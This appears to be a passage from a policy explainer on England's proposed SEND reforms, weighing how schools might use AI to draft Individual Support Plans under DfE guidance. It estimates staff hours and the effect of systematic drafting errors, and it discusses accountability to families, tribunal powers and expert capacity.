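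| How a school might read the guidance | What Owen's teacher could do |
|---|---|
| An ISP is a support plan under a new name | Ask AI for a first draft and check it, as she may now |
| An ISP is a statutory document, and AI may draft those if a professional reviews them properly | Ask for a draft, but give it a "significant" review |
| An ISP is a statutory document, and staff must write those themselves | Use AI to summarise his records, then write the plan |

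The first reading fits the guidance's only example of a statutory document, an EHCP contribution, which feeds into a plan that families can enforce. An ISP would be closer in content to the support plans that schools write today. But a document that an Act of Parliament requires is statutory in the ordinary sense of the word, and a school would find it awkward to argue otherwise.

The second reading is the most plausible because the exclusion's wording allows AI drafting with proper review, but schools would find it hard to follow. The average primary described earlier has eight or nine pupils with EHCPs, so its SENCO can give each contribution close attention. The same school would have about 40 ISPs, and staff would revise some of them several times a year. If every ISP needed a significant review, SENCOs would need to know what counts as significant, which the guidance doesn't define.

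On the third reading, the DfE's May 2026 permission would largely end when the duty began. This seems unlikely, since the department wants to reduce SENCOs' paperwork, but the present text can be read that way.

The DfE has until at least 2029 to rewrite the line. It could set the level of review by what depends on each part of the plan, rather than by whether the law requires the document. A sentence about picture cards needs a quick check by someone who knows Owen, while one about how often he sees a therapist needs checking against the therapist's report.

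A legal duty could also matter under data protection law. If the law required the plan and made the school responsible for the help in it, a decision about that help would more clearly count as significant. A SENCO who approved AI-written ISPs without reading them would then have a weaker defence.

### How many hours would ISPs take?

In 2025–26, 1,858,327 pupils had SEN, with or without an EHCP, and would need an ISP. *Radical expansion in rights for children with SEND* gives a lower figure, "more than one million", because it counts only pupils without enforceable rights. Neither figure includes students at further education colleges, who would also have ISPs.

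The table uses the invented times from the earlier example: an hour per plan without AI, or ten minutes plus checking with it.

| Method | Staff hours a year, one version of each plan | Staff hours a year, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.86 million | 5.57 million |
| AI draft, 25-minute check | 1.08 million | 3.25 million |
| AI draft, 5-minute check | 0.46 million | 1.39 million |

Writing one version of every plan without AI would take a year's work from about 1,160 full-time staff, assuming each works 1,600 hours. Using AI drafts and checking them properly would still save around 770,000 hours, equal to about 480 full-time staff. Many schools already write support plans, so much of this work is not new.

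These numbers are the best argument for letting AI draft ISPs, because if schools had a legal duty to write them but no extra time, they would probably copy a lot of them.

But drafting on this scale would repeat any systematic fault across many plans. If the same product wrote the first draft of half of all ISPs, and added an unsupported item of help to one draft in 50, about 18,600 drafts would be faulty. Nearly 1,900 children would still have the wrong item in their plan if staff caught nine out of ten of these faults, and 9,300 would if staff caught only half.

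A primary school with 40 ISPs would see about one such draft a year. Its SENCO would delete the item and have no reason to suspect a pattern.

A standard digital format could let researchers, with suitable safeguards, compare thousands of plans and see whether, for example, autistic girls were getting different help from autistic boys with similar needs. The supplier could then correct the tool for every school at once, which nobody can do with the habits of thousands of teachers.

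### Who would answer to families?

Schools would take on much of the responsibility that councils have now. They would have the legal duty to deliver the educational part of an EHCP, and parents with concerns about delivery would go to the school first.

The SEND tribunal would still hear appeals about whether a child should be assessed, whether the child needs a package and, if so, which one. It could overturn a council's choice of school but could no longer name a different one. The ISP would set out the details of a child's provision. There would no longer be a separate right to appeal against those details, although parents could use them as evidence in other appeals.

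This would change how parents can challenge a plan that software has made vague. If software changed Owen's weekly therapy to "regular input" in his EHCP today, his parents could ask the tribunal to restore the detail. After the change, that detail would belong in his ISP, and they would have to go to the school's complaints panel instead. Someone therefore needs to check an ISP's wording as carefully as an officer should now check an EHCP's, even though an ISP may look like routine school paperwork.

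In return, the DfE proposes to strengthen the school complaints process. Schools would have clear deadlines for handling complaints, and a panel considering a SEND complaint would include a specialist independent of the school and its trust. The department is also exploring independent scrutiny of complaints data to identify schools where parents' complaints are often upheld. Disability discrimination claims against schools could still go to the tribunal.

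The charities in the Disabled Children's Partnership argue, in *SEND Reform — Here's the Latest*, that ISPs will work only if schools have a duty to deliver what is in them. The DfE has proposed a duty to "record and monitor" needs and provision. It also describes schools as "accountable and responsible" for delivering the provision, but how parents could enforce this still has to be settled in the Bill. The difference between a duty to produce plans and a duty to deliver them matters more with AI, because a school could produce the plans with very little work and not give any child more help.

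In the Education Committee's *Letter to Minister of State for School Standards* (2026), its chair, Helen Hayes, welcomed the ambition of the reforms but raised similar concerns about staff capacity and weaker accountability, including the changes to the tribunal's powers. A petition by Chetwynd, *Protect legal right to support for children with SEND*, had more than 40,000 signatures when Parliament's website recorded the government's reply of 22 June. In that reply, ministers said the reforms would strengthen legal duties in mainstream schools and keep statutory support for children with complex needs.

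Owen has no right to a written plan while he is on SEN support, so he would gain that right. But a child who qualifies for an EHCP today and would not qualify for a specialist package would get an ISP instead of a plan that the tribunal can change.

Ofsted would assess the quality of ISPs and how schools use them. Inspectors could easily check whether each plan has an outcome and a review date, but AI is good at producing both, so this check would tell them little about whether pupils get the help. They would learn more by picking Owen's plan and asking to see his language group. The DfE is also considering peer review between schools and audits by outside experts.

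### Would there be enough people to check the plans?

Tes' *Government warned of ‘critical’ risks to SEND reforms* (2026) reports warnings to ministers that a shortage of experts, teacher burnout and a backlash from parents could undermine the reforms. All three would make AI drafts riskier. A school without access to a therapist cannot ask one to check a sentence about Owen's language, and a tired teacher is more likely to approve a mistake.

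The DfE plans to spend money before the duty begins. Over three years, it plans to give mainstream schools, colleges and nurseries £1.6 billion for inclusion and to spend more than £200 million on training. A further £1.8 billion would pay for "Experts at Hand", a scheme to bring therapists, educational psychologists and specialist teachers into schools. The DfE expects the scheme to provide an average primary school with the equivalent of 40 days of support a year by the end of 2028–29.

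For a school with about 40 ISPs, that is one day per pupil, which would be a real improvement for many schools. But the experts would spend much of that time training staff and working with groups, especially at first, so they would have less than a day to review each plan.

School leaders seem cautiously supportive. At a UK Parliament education committee hearing in April, Margaret Mulholland of the Association of School and College Leaders said the reforms point "in the right direction". She also asked what had happened to the promised cross-party commitment, since a ten-year programme would have to last through at least one general election. Schools would write ISPs for most of that time, and the experts would need to stay long enough to help check them.
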